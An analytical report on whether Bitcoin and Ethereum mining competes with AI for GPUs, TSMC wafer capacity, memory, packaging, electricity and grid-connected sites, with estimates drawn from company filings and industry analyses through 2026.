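Most of the other cards went up for sale or stood idle. Prices had already been falling for months, partly because miners knew the switch was coming. In China, sellers who had once charged triple the list price for an RTX 3080 told the South China Morning Post that prices had reached their "lowest level ever".

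The mining network's graphics cards could in principle have done a lot of machine learning. If they had all been RTX 3080s, there would have been about 9 million of them. Each can do roughly 60 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode used for training, so together they would have equalled about 540,000 H100s, or a third of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2023. The real total was lower because many miners had older cards or AMD cards without matrix units.

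Little of the miners' hardware could help to train a large model. An RTX 3080 usually has 10 gigabytes of memory, so it would take ten just to hold a model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each. Training takes several times as much memory, and the cards have to exchange data constantly. Most mining rigs connected their cards through very slow links, which is fine for mining because each card works independently.

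Hut 8 and HIVE, two large mining companies, announced that they would use their GPUs for AI and scientific computing while expanding their Bitcoin mining, but Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported heavy losses. CoreWeave, which started in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto, did much better. It had begun to rent out GPUs by 2019, well before Ethereum's switch. It became a major supplier of computing to AI companies mainly by buying new data-centre chips, because its old mining cards could not substitute for them. Mining had given the company experience in buying and running GPUs in bulk.

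### Did mining distort the price-performance trend?

In the summer of 2021, the RTX 3080 sold on StockX for 2.38 times its list price, so a dollar bought less than half as much computing power as it would have at list price. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. At that rate, the markup offset about three years of progress. The loss was temporary, and it would not appear in measurements based on list prices.

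Mining had a much smaller effect on the long-term price trend. AI Impacts collected about 38,000 actual selling prices for 352 GPUs, mainly from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. From 2011 to early 2020, the lowest price per unit of 32-bit computing speed fell at a rate equal to a tenfold drop in about 17 years. The first mining boom appears in the data as a price rise in 2017. With only the data up to the end of 2016, the tenfold drop takes about 16 years. Both rates are around 13% a year, so the boom hardly changed the trend. The 16-bit price data cover only two years before the boom, which is too short a period to tell whether it changed that trend.

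Mining could still have raised list prices if AMD and Nvidia charged more for new cards because miners would pay it. The standstill in list prices after 2017 is consistent with this, but AI Impacts found a similar pause between early 2009 and 2011, when mining was too small to affect prices, so the later pause could also have happened without mining.

The more recent estimate of 49% a year does not have this problem, because its data begin after Ethereum mining ended and cover chips that miners rarely bought.

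## Do mining chips and AI chips compete for the same factories?

Mining ASICs and AI accelerators are both made from advanced logic wafers, but accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. In 2025, shortages of memory and packaging held back accelerator production, so mining did little to limit it. In 2026 logic wafers became scarce too, and miners and AI companies now compete for them. But mining probably uses only about 2% of the world's most advanced wafers. Phones and PCs use far more, and AI companies gain capacity mainly by displacing phone and PC chips.

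### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the logic wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometre nodes. TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers it sells from each node, so Epoch AI works it out from revenue:

wafers worldwide = TSMC's revenue from the node / (price per wafer × TSMC's share of world output).

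TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If each wafer sold for $20,000 and TSMC made 90% of the world's output, the world total was about 445,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates how many of them became AI chips by adding the chips sold to those still in stock, then dividing by the number of working chips per wafer.

A second calculation, in Epoch AI's dataset of chip components, gives slightly different shares: 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. The logic shares differ mainly because the estimates of total supply differ. Both 12% of about 3.35 million wafers and 10% of 3.8 million are roughly 400,000 wafers. The table uses the second calculation.

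| Component | Four designers' share of supply, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Their spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 66% | 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | not stated | 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic wafers | 7% | 10% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | not stated | not stated | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

Packaging ran short first. The four designers used 98 to 99% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, in the winter of 2024–25. TSMC then nearly doubled that capacity within a year, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month, and the four designers' share fell to about 85%.

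The designers' share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by contrast, rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because each chip now carries much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100. The United States also restricted HBM exports to China from December 2024, which freed supply for American buyers. Chinese companies had stocked up beforehand, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines at SK Hynix, a large Korean memory maker.

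In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The increase is probably real, because the ranges for the two estimates overlap only if memory cost much more than estimated in 2024 and much less in 2025, while all the other components cost less than estimated in 2024 and more in 2025.

Logic was easier to get because so many other products use it. An AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker, but it couldn't outbid anyone for HBM or CoWoS, since other AI companies were already buying nearly all of both. So if miners had given up their wafers in 2025, few additional accelerators would have come of it. The number a manufacturer can finish is

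accelerators = the smallest of (working dies / dies per chip, HBM stacks / stacks per chip, packages that the CoWoS lines can complete),

and more wafers raise only the first of these.

### The shortage of N3 wafers in 2026

The best-selling accelerators of 2025 used versions of N5, while N3 mostly went into phones and PCs. That changed when Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to N3. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that AI would account for just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and for 86% in 2027.

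The jump from 10% to 60% is partly due to the figures covering different things. Epoch AI counts only accelerators and compares them with the combined output of N5 and N3. SemiAnalysis looks at N3 alone and includes the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI data centres. But the number of wafers used for AI has clearly risen a great deal too. Reported capacity suggests that TSMC will make about 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, so AI's share would be about 1.1 million, nearly three times what the four designers used on both nodes in 2025. AI would also use N5 wafers in 2026, since Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of its older Blackwell chips, which are made on N5, than Rubins that year.

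The exact split of N3 output is uncertain. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, or about 23% of the total. Two months earlier, Bajarin (2026) modeled Apple's share alone at 37% in *The Reordering To AI/HPC*. At least one of the estimates must be off, because 37% for Apple and nearly 60% for AI would leave almost nothing for Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, which also use N3.

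TSMC has expanded its 3nm (N3) capacity faster than analysts expected. In November 2025, Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (2025) reported that JPMorgan forecast 140,000 to 145,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, although Nvidia had asked for 160,000. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC had already reached 160,000 to 175,000 by the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) expected 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter.

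Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply, and he called the year's growth "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The latest report on allocation, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), appeared in the trade newspaper Digitimes in September. It reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply. Nvidia and Apple still had most of the capacity, and Amazon's chip division was getting more N3 wafers than before.

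N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue also rose, from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's report on the October earnings call. TSMC's total revenue grew by 39% over the same nine months, so N3 revenue must have grown by about 63%. Reported N3 output grew by only about a third, so either the output figures are too low or the average N3 wafer became about 20% more expensive.

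Analysts disagree about which shortage matters most. In January, Bajarin considered CoWoS packaging the binding constraint and didn't expect relief before 2028. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was easing and wafers had become the main obstacle. In May, Epoch AI identified memory as the main shortage and expected it to last through 2027. Part of the disagreement may arise because TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make, so CoWoS capacity may look tight or adequate depending on how many wafers an analyst expects. Packaging also has more alternatives than wafers or memory, because outside companies can do some of the work and Intel offers a competing process that Google and Amazon have begun to use.

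Adding N3 capacity will take a while because a factory first needs more cleanroom, the dust-free space where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. In the meantime, the company is converting N5 equipment to N3 and moving some processing steps to other factories. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its planned level, but it has made an exception for N3, and new factories are due to start production in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028.

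### Mining orders at TSMC, 2017 to 2019

TSMC has had one large boom in mining orders, and it ended badly. In January 2018, the company attributed its 10% revenue growth in the previous quarter to new phones and mining. On the *Q4 2017 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018), co-chief executive Mark Liu said that demand from miners had surged and was hard to forecast, but would last as long as mining was profitable.

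TSMC said in its first-quarter results that strong demand from miners had partly made up for weak phone orders that winter. In TSMC's *Q1 2018 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018), Wei told analysts that the 16- and 12-nanometre lines were full, and that the company had started production early at a new factory in Nanjing because demand for 16-nanometre chips was so high. On the same call, though, TSMC lowered its 2018 growth forecast from 10–15% to about 10%, citing uncertainty about mining as one reason.

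Bitmain was the largest buyer of mining chips, and its Antminer S9 used a 16-nanometre chip. CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018) reports that the company spent $1.5 billion on making, packaging and testing chips in the first half of 2018. TSMC was its main supplier, with a share of nearly 60%, according to CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Forecasts Weaker Crypto Mining Demand in Q4* (2018).

If TSMC received 60% of the $1.5 billion, Bitmain provided roughly $0.9 billion of its revenue in six months, or about 5.5%. But most of that money went to one generation of factories, those making 16- and 20-nanometre chips. These nodes brought in 22% of wafer revenue in the first quarter, or up to $1.9 billion, so Bitmain's $450 million or so every three months could have been as much as a quarter of that. Losing a customer that provided a small share of TSMC's total revenue could therefore leave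 a lot of capacity idle in particular factories.

The orders fell within months. In the summer TSMC still reported strong mining demand but expected it to drop in the third quarter, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Taiwan Semiconductor Expects Cryptocurrency Mining Demand to Decrease from Q2*. By October the company had cut its forecast for the third time that year, blaming "continued weakness" in mining. Bloomberg Opinion's *TSMC's Troubles Piling Up Show Risk for Global Tech* (2018) calculated that TSMC now expected as little as half the growth it had forecast in January. CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Reports 'Big Drop' in Crypto Mining Revenue* quotes Wei as blaming a sudden fall in demand rather than hidden stocks of unsold chips. He declined to give a mining forecast for 2019 because the business was too volatile.

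Miners could afford more in 2021, when they earned about 900 new coins a day. At $50,000 a coin, that was about $16 billion a year. If they could spend 40% of it on machines, as a rough upper limit, they had about $6.6 billion for hardware. Foundries received only part of this, because machine makers charged high prices during the boom.

Samsung has also made mining chips, including one on its first 3-nanometre process. Mining chips suit a process that still has many defects because they are small. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 88% of 0.25 cm² dies have no defects, compared with 2% of 8 cm² dies. A foundry struggling to attract designers of large chips can therefore still sell wafers to a mining company.

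### How many wafers does mining use now?

Nobody publishes the number of wafers that go into mining machines, but it follows from three quantities:

wafers per year = new hash rate per year × chip area per TH/s / usable area per wafer.

The growth of the network is a poor guide to how much hash rate miners buy each year, because they also replace old machines. Bitcoin's hash rate fell by 8% in the year to November 2026, yet miners still bought new ones. A better guide is how much they can afford. At November's prices, mining rewards come to $10 billion a year, and miners spend at most about 40% of that, or $4 billion, on hardware. An Antminer S21 XP costs $25.70 per TH/s, so $4 billion buys about 160 EH/s. At the $12.50 or less per TH/s that PowerCompute paid, it buys at least 320 EH/s. The middle estimate here is 200 EH/s, and the low estimate is 100 EH/s because few miners have much reason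 to buy at current profits.

The area of mining chips has to be estimated from the heat they give off. The S21 XP mining machine uses 13.5 joules per trillion attempts, so it gives off 13.5 watts for each trillion attempts per second (TH/s). Nvidia's H100 gives off 700 watts from a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 0.9 watts per square millimetre if all the heat comes from the processor. Mining chips run at a lower voltage to save energy, so they should give off less heat per square millimetre. Assuming 0.5 watts per square millimetre, each TH/s takes 27 square millimetres of silicon, or 14 if the chips give off 1 watt per square millimetre.

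The price of a mining machine limits how much chip area it can contain. A $17,500 wafer with 65,000 square millimetres of usable area costs 27 cents per square millimetre. A machine that sells for $12.50 per TH/s therefore can't contain more than 46 square millimetres per TH/s, even if its maker spends nothing on anything else.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines per year | 100 EH/s | 200 EH/s | 320 EH/s |
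| Chip area per TH/s | 14 mm² | 27 mm² | 46 mm² |
| Wafers per year | 22,000 | 83,000 | 226,000 |
| Share of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers (2025 output) | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |

The high case is close to an upper limit because it assumes the makers spend all of the $4 billion on wafers. The figures would be higher in a boom. When bitcoin peaked in October 2025, a coin cost about twice as much as in late November 2026, so miners spending the same share of their income could have bought about twice as many wafers. But the calculation assumes that every new machine uses an advanced chip, which makes the figures too high because some use older nodes.

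The middle estimate is about a fifth of what the four AI designers used in 2025, and about 7% of the N3 wafers that AI is expected to use in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers, or about 109,000, would be enough for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. By that ratio, 83,000 wafers would make about half a million GPUs, which would be a useful addition only if Nvidia could also get the HBM and packaging for them.

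Miners also compete with AI companies less directly than this suggests. Bitdeer's first mining chip uses a 4-nanometre process from TSMC's N5 generation, and an N5 line can't make Rubin chips, which use N3. But the lines are partly interchangeable in the longer run, because TSMC can convert N5 equipment to N3. Mining orders that keep an N5 line busy therefore leave TSMC with one less line to convert.

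### Who gets scarce wafers

During a shortage, a foundry could raise prices until demand fell to match supply. TSMC has raised its prices, and TechNode reported in June that the company planned a further increase of up to 15% for N3 in the second half of 2026. According to Fudzilla's account of JPMorgan's report, some customers paid up to twice the normal price for priority, and these rush orders made up about 10% of production.

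Miners are badly placed to bid against AI chip buyers for wafers, because silicon makes up a larger share of the price of their machines. By the middle estimate above, a mining machine contains about $7.30 of silicon per TH/s, which is between 28% and 58% of its price. A 15% rise in the wafer price therefore adds 4 to 9% to the cost of the machine, and miners can't recover the increase because the mining reward doesn't grow. In Nvidia's B200, the processor dies account for about 3% of the price, so the same rise adds less than half a percent.

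A foundry has to keep its factories busy for years, so it considers more than price. Bajarin puts the cost of a new factory at about $30 billion and says that it loses money if it runs below 75 to 80% of capacity. TSMC therefore prefers customers who are likely to keep ordering, and in 2026 it has been able to choose. Chiam and colleagues write that it is giving AI companies clear priority over consumer electronics. AI companies buy larger chips with more expensive packaging, provide most of TSMC's growth and have committed to buying computing capacity for several years. TSMC also checks whether the demand is real. Wei said in October that it had sent its own teams to look at the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States.

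Mining companies can't offer that kind of assurance. Their demand depends on a coin price that can halve within a year, and a new factory takes longer than that to build. TSMC said in October 2026 that it would add another N3 factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and it doesn't expect production there until the first half of 2028. A factory built on that schedule to meet miners' demand in early 2018 would have opened after they had stopped ordering.

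A foundry can shift risk to the buyer by asking for payment in advance. Bitmain paid TSMC ahead of delivery and then was left with many mining machines it couldn't sell. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO (Part 2)* reports that Bitmain wrote down its inventory by $391 million in the first half of 2018, and that new investors essentially rescued it when it nearly ran out of cash. A buyer with that history would probably have to pay in advance again, and most miners now earn too little to do so.

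Large customers have reserved most of what TSMC can make. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reported in February that N3 was fully booked through 2026 and 2027. Fudzilla adds that miners can expect "slim pickings", though this may be the site's own guess and not part of JPMorgan's report.

Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* puts demand for leading-edge wafers at 110 to 120% of TSMC's capacity, which would leave 9 to 17% of that demand unmet. Samsung and Intel are the obvious alternatives, but Samsung has also won orders from Tesla and Nvidia, so it may not have spare capacity for miners for much longer.

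### What happens to phones, PCs and ordinary memory

AI companies could get many more wafers from phone makers than from miners. Phones use about five times as many N3 wafers as mining uses advanced wafers of any kind. At the start of 2026, phone companies had ordered enough chips for sales to grow slightly. By March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would instead fall by more than 10% because memory had become so expensive. The resulting drop in chip orders would free wafers for AI.

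TSMC's results for the third quarter fit this only partly. Wei said that consumer markets were suffering from higher component prices, but TSMC's revenue from phone chips still rose 10% from the previous quarter. Some of that rise is seasonal, and some phone makers have moved to N2, where wafers cost more. The shift is clearer over a longer period. High-performance computing, TSMC's category for AI chips, other large processors and mining chips, grew from 55% of revenue at the end of 2025 to 68% three quarters later. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion, while revenue from phones and everything else combined stayed about the same.

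Memory has become scarce for phones and PCs in a different way. HBM and ordinary memory are both DRAM, and makers produce them from the same kind of wafer. According to Chiam and colleagues, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation. Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026. At three times the capacity per gigabyte, it would take up about 23% of the wafers:

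(0.09 × 3) / (0.09 × 3 + 0.91) ≈ 0.23.

AI servers also need more ordinary DRAM. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Rubin systems comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation.

The same ratio limits how much AI companies gain when people buy fewer phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free memory equal, in gigabytes, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But the freed wafers would make only a third as many gigabytes of HBM, or about 27% of demand. The analysts expected a fall of 10 to 15%, which would free enough wafers to meet 11 to 16% of HBM demand, and they think memory makers had already planned for that fall.

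Memory makers may not want to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. HBM used to be much more profitable, but ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it is now about as profitable, or more so. Phone and PC makers can therefore still get memory, but many of their customers won't pay the resulting prices. AI companies will probably have to pay more for HBM in their contracts for 2027.

### GPU rental prices

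GPU rental prices show how scarce computing is for people who don't buy their own chips. If rents followed the 49% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, the rent for an existing chip would fall by about a third each year (1 − 1/1.49 = 0.33), or about 12% in four months.

GPU rents rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, whereas the earlier trend would have lowered them by about 12%. This left them roughly 50% above trend (1.30/0.88 = 1.48). Even chips of the H100's generation, by then almost two generations old, kept getting more expensive to rent without a long contract. In early 2026, Chiam and colleagues asked every GPU rental company they knew for a small group of chips and found that other customers had already reserved everything. Listed prices understate such a shortage because some customers can't rent chips at any quoted price.

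Mining can't explain much of the rise in rents, because few of the miners in the Pearl boom of 2026 used data-centre chips. A shortage of finished data centres would raise rents just as a shortage of chips does, and Microsoft said it spent less than planned in the third quarter because data-centre capacity was delivered late. But Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei as saying that cloud companies told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and that they had begun arranging their power supply five or six years earlier.

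## Are miners and AI companies now competing for electricity and sites?

Miners and AI companies both want sites that already have a large grid connection, and an AI tenant can pay several times as much per megawatt-hour as mining earns. Mining companies are therefore shifting towards leasing their sites to AI companies, and much of the competition is now over whether a mining company uses its electricity for mining or leases the site. These companies' sites still supply only a small part of the electricity that AI uses.

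### Why a grid connection is scarce

A 500-megawatt (MW) data centre uses about as much electricity as 400,000 American homes. Before connecting it, the utility has to check that its lines can carry the load, build a substation with large transformers and sometimes add a power station.

Getting power for a new site can take years. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that TeraWulf, an American mining company that now leases data centres, is seeking a gigawatt for a new site in Kentucky. The first 500 MW should start to arrive in 2028. The second 500 MW depends on a gas plant that still needs the state regulator's approval and isn't due until 2031, though TeraWulf hopes to get part of the power in 2029.

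The wait is much shorter at a site with a working connection. Riot Platforms, one of the largest American miners, leased 910 MW at Corsicana, Texas, to an unnamed AI developer in November 2026. According to 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026), Riot plans to deliver the first 400 MW in September 2027, ten months after signing, and the rest by July 2028.

On Riot Platforms' earnings call in August, chief executive Jason Les said the two binding constraints on AI were "power and execution", both of which Riot sells. The cloud companies that complained to TSMC about chips rather than power had arranged their power years earlier, so they have less need to rent a miner's site than a fast-growing AI developer does.

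AI tenants can outbid miners because electricity is a small part of their costs. Suppose each GB300, with its share of the server and network, draws 2 kilowatts. One megawatt then runs 500 of them, which cost about $21 million, or $5.2 million a year over four years. Rent adds around $2 million a year, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.4 million. If the electricity price doubled, the tenant's total cost would rise by only 6%. Riot's mining business spent 46% of its revenue on electricity in the first quarter of 2026, even after credits from the grid operator.

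### What an AI tenant can reuse

The tenant can't use the mining machines, because chips that can only compute hashes can't run AI models. The owner has to move, sell or scrap the machines.

| Part of the site | Can an AI tenant use it? |
|---|---|
| Land | Yes, if there is room for larger buildings |
| Grid connection and substation | Yes, usually the most valuable part |
| Power contract | Often, though a contract that lets the supplier interrupt service suits AI badly |
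| Mining sheds | Rarely; AI needs sealed buildings with stronger floors |
| Cooling | No; most mining machines need only fans, while dense AI racks need liquid cooling |
| Backup power | Has to be built; miners simply stop during a power cut |
| Fibre | Usually has to be added; mining sends very little data |

Cooling is the largest technical difference between mining and AI sites. An Antminer S21 XP gives off 3.6 kilowatts of heat, and a row of them can blow the hot air out of the shed. A rack of 72 GB300s gives off about 100 kilowatts from the GPUs alone.

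The new construction costs far more than the mining equipment it replaces. TeraWulf puts the cost at about $8.9 million per megawatt of computing equipment at its Lake Mariner site in New York, and expects $10 to $12 million per megawatt at a later project in Kentucky. A tenant about to install $21 million of chips per megawatt can easily care more about the time saved than the cost of the building.

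### What a megawatt-hour earns

Riot does both kinds of business, so its figures allow a comparison. Subtracting the second-quarter mining figures in Riot Platforms (2026) from those for the first half of the year gives the first quarter, when Riot mined 1,473 coins worth $111.9 million. Electricity cost $72.3 million, before $21.0 million in credits for switching off when the grid was short of power.

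*Riot Announces First Quarter 2026 Production and Operations Updates* gives an average power cost, after those credits, of 3.0 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dividing $51.3 million by that price gives about 1.71 million megawatt-hours (MWh). As a check, Riot Platforms' average hash rate of 36.4 EH/s at 20.2 J/TH requires 735 MW, or 1.59 million MWh over the quarter. Cooling could account for the remaining 7%.

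The comparison uses a lease that an AI developer signed in August 2026 for 191 MW at Riot's site in Rockdale, Texas. Riot expects the lease to bring in $9.1 billion of revenue over 20 years, and an average of $365 to $411 million a year after running costs. The 191 MW covers only the computing equipment. If cooling and other losses add 30%, the site can draw up to 2.18 million MWh a year. The table's building cost is an assumed $10 million per megawatt, repaid over 20 years at 8% interest.

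| Per MWh from the grid | Mining, first quarter of 2026 | Rockdale lease |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $65 | $209 |
| Left after electricity and other running costs | $27 | $168 to $189 |
| Cost of mining machines or of the building | $45 | $89 |
| Left after equipment or building | −$18 | $78 to $100 |

The mining loss depends partly on Riot writing off its machines over three years. If they last six, this cost halves and mining makes a profit of about $5 per MWh, which is still far below the lease. The lease figures are forecasts, though, and they average 20 years of rent that probably starts lower and rises.

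Mining has become less profitable since then. On 6 December, mining revenue was $19.04 a day per PH/s. At that rate, Riot's machines would bring in about $36 per MWh, slightly less than the $38 per MWh Riot spent on electricity and other running costs in the first quarter.

The Corsicana lease shows more directly how much the grid connection is worth. The rent averages about $1.8 billion a year, and the tenant pays most of the running costs. Riot estimates the construction cost at $6 million per megawatt, or $5.5 billion in total. Repaying that over the 15-year lease at 8% interest would take about $640 million a year. The remaining rent, roughly $1.2 billion a year or $1.3 million per megawatt, pays for the land, the grid connection, the early delivery date and Riot's risk. Riot could hardly charge so much if the tenant could get a similar site elsewhere.

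Newer leases also seem to pay more, as revenue per megawatt of leased capacity suggests.

| Lease | Capacity | Revenue per MW per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific, mainly to CoreWeave (first signed in 2024) | 485 MW now billed | over $1.4 million |
| Core Scientific to AMD (2026) | 530 MW | over $1.7 million |
| Riot at Rockdale (August 2026) | 191 MW | $2.4 million |
| Riot at Corsicana (November 2026) | 910 MW | $2.1 million |

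The lease terms differ too much to establish a precise trend. The way landlords and tenants split construction and running costs varies from lease to lease, and yearly increases raise the average rent over a long lease.

### The shift from mining in 2026

Core Scientific, once among the largest listed miners in North America, has gone furthest in replacing mining with AI hosting and plans to stop mining by 31 December 2026. Its main tenant is CoreWeave, a former mining company. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Core Scientific's results for 2025 and from two reports on its latest quarter, NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) and 채's *채굴은 750만 달러 매출총손실, 임대는 마진 60%…코어사이언티픽이 채굴을 버리는 이유* (2026).

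| Quarter | Leasing to AI tenants | Own mining | Mining for others | Leasing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 15.0 | 57.4 | 8.7 | 18% |
| Q4 2025 | 31.3 | 42.2 | 6.3 | 39% |
| Q3 2026 | 215.4 | 12.3 | 5.2 | 92% |

In the latest quarter, leasing had a gross profit of $128.4 million, while the company's own mining had a gross loss of $7.5 million. By the end of September, Core Scientific was running almost 50% fewer mining machines than at the end of 2025. Leaving early cost money too. The company wrote down its mining assets by $266.5 million in the first quarter and paid $41.9 million in the second to get out of a contract for mining chips. (Its net income of $1.18 billion in the third quarter says little about either business, because much of it came from a change in the value of warrants, which are rights to buy its shares.)

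TeraWulf earned $63 million from high-performance computing (HPC) leases in the third quarter, about 83% of its revenue, while its mining revenue fell 69.5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). Cipher Digital, another miner, recorded its first lease revenue in the same quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). CleanSpark has signed a lease worth $6.6 billion. PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) lists American Bitcoin and BitFuFu among the few companies still built around mining.

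A company can sign data-centre leases and keep mining, as Riot has done. At the end of March 2026 it had 26% more hash rate installed than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it mined 16% more coins. Mining still provided $116 million of its $181.4 million in revenue, while data centres provided only $18.4 million. More than half of that $18.4 million was reimbursement for fitting out the tenant's space, so rent was about 5% of total revenue. Most of Riot's leased capacity won't be ready until 2027 or 2028, and until then it can keep earning money from the mining machines it already owns.

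### How much electricity each uses

Nobody meters the whole Bitcoin network, but its hash rate and the efficiency of its machines give a range for its power use. At the late-November hash rate of 1,039 EH/s, the network would use 9 gigawatts (GW) if every miner had the best machine on sale, at 9 J/TH. It would use 23 GW if every machine ran at 22 J/TH, the least efficient level that a miner paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour could then afford. Riot's machines averaged about 20 J/TH in the spring. A network average of 16 to 20 J/TH seems plausible and gives 17 to 21 GW, or about 145 to 180 terawatt-hours a year, excluding cooling.

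AI's electricity use can be estimated from the number of chips. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. If other operators were similar, the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation needed 13 to 18 GW, about the same as Bitcoin mining. Since then Bitcoin's hash rate has stayed roughly level while AI companies have kept adding chips. If there are 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with four-fifths of them running at slightly under a kilowatt each, AI will need around 40 GW. These figures are for data-centre capacity, and average consumption is lower. But many operators have less efficient chips than OpenAI, which would raise the total.

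Mining companies' sites make up a small part of that. At the end of September, Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW and TeraWulf for 102 MW, and Riot had delivered 25 MW. Together these come to 612 MW, or about 1.5% of 40 GW. Their signed leases cover much more. Core Scientific (2026) reports about 1.1 GW leased, Riot has 1.15 GW, and TeraWulf expects to have about 440 MW running at Lake Mariner by the end of March 2027. Most of this capacity, roughly 2.7 GW in all, should be ready by the end of 2028.

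If AI data centres keep adding 25 GW a year, about the pace these estimates imply for 2026, the 2.1 GW still to come would be around 4% of two years' growth. Other miners' leases might double that. So mining companies probably own less than a tenth of the AI capacity planned for the next two years, and some of that is on sites that never held mining machines. Even if AI companies took over the electricity supply of every Bitcoin miner in the world, they would use it all within a year at the current pace of growth.

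A few of these sites could make a large difference to an individual developer that is short of computing power next year. The 910 MW at Corsicana equals almost half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

### What happens to Bitcoin when miners leave

Bitcoin keeps paying out the same number of coins when miners switch off, because the software lowers the difficulty. If a fraction x of the hash rate leaves and the coin's price stays the same, revenue for each remaining machine rises by a factor of

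1 / (1 − x).

A 10% exit therefore gives everyone else 11% more. That makes mining more attractive and discourages further exits.

The exits so far have been too small to help the remaining miners much. Core Scientific's own mining revenue in the third quarter was only about 0.4% of all mining rewards, so its departure will raise other miners' income by about 0.4%. Bitcoin's hash rate fell 8% in the year to November 2026, but the lower coin price can explain most of that drop even if AI had no effect. The growth of Riot, which mined 3.9% of the coins, also shows that some hash rate moves between companies instead of leaving the network.

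Higher mining revenue won't bring miners back to the best sites. Revenue would have to rise from $65 to about $161 per MWh to leave Riot with as much as the low estimate for the Rockdale lease. At the coin price of early 2026, the network's hash rate would have to fall by about 60% for that to happen. Other miners would stop the fall long before then by expanding wherever electricity is cheap and AI companies don't want to build. The leases also last 15 to 20 years, so a landlord can't easily return to mining when the coin's price recovers.

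Mining will probably move towards sites that suit AI badly, such as those that are small, remote or poorly connected to fibre, or whose power the supplier can cut off at short notice. Miners there will face less competition from AI companies, but they will still face the halving of bitcoin's block reward expected in 2028.

### Finance, permits and chips

A company that leases out a building has to pay for construction before it collects rent. Core Scientific spent $985.1 million on construction and equipment in the third quarter, more than seven times its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Ehsan (2026), in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining*, points to the company's heavy debt and dependence on one dominant tenant, and notes that its shares kept falling even as it set a date for leaving mining.

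Lenders also worry about the tenants, who are often young companies that spend more than they earn. TeraWulf's 20-year lease to Anthropic is worth about $19 billion, and Google has agreed to take over the lease or pay down debt if Anthropic defaults after the lease starts. Google's support ends if Anthropic gets a good enough credit rating. At Rockdale, Riot is using a $573 million loan from Morgan Stanley until similar support for its tenant is in place.

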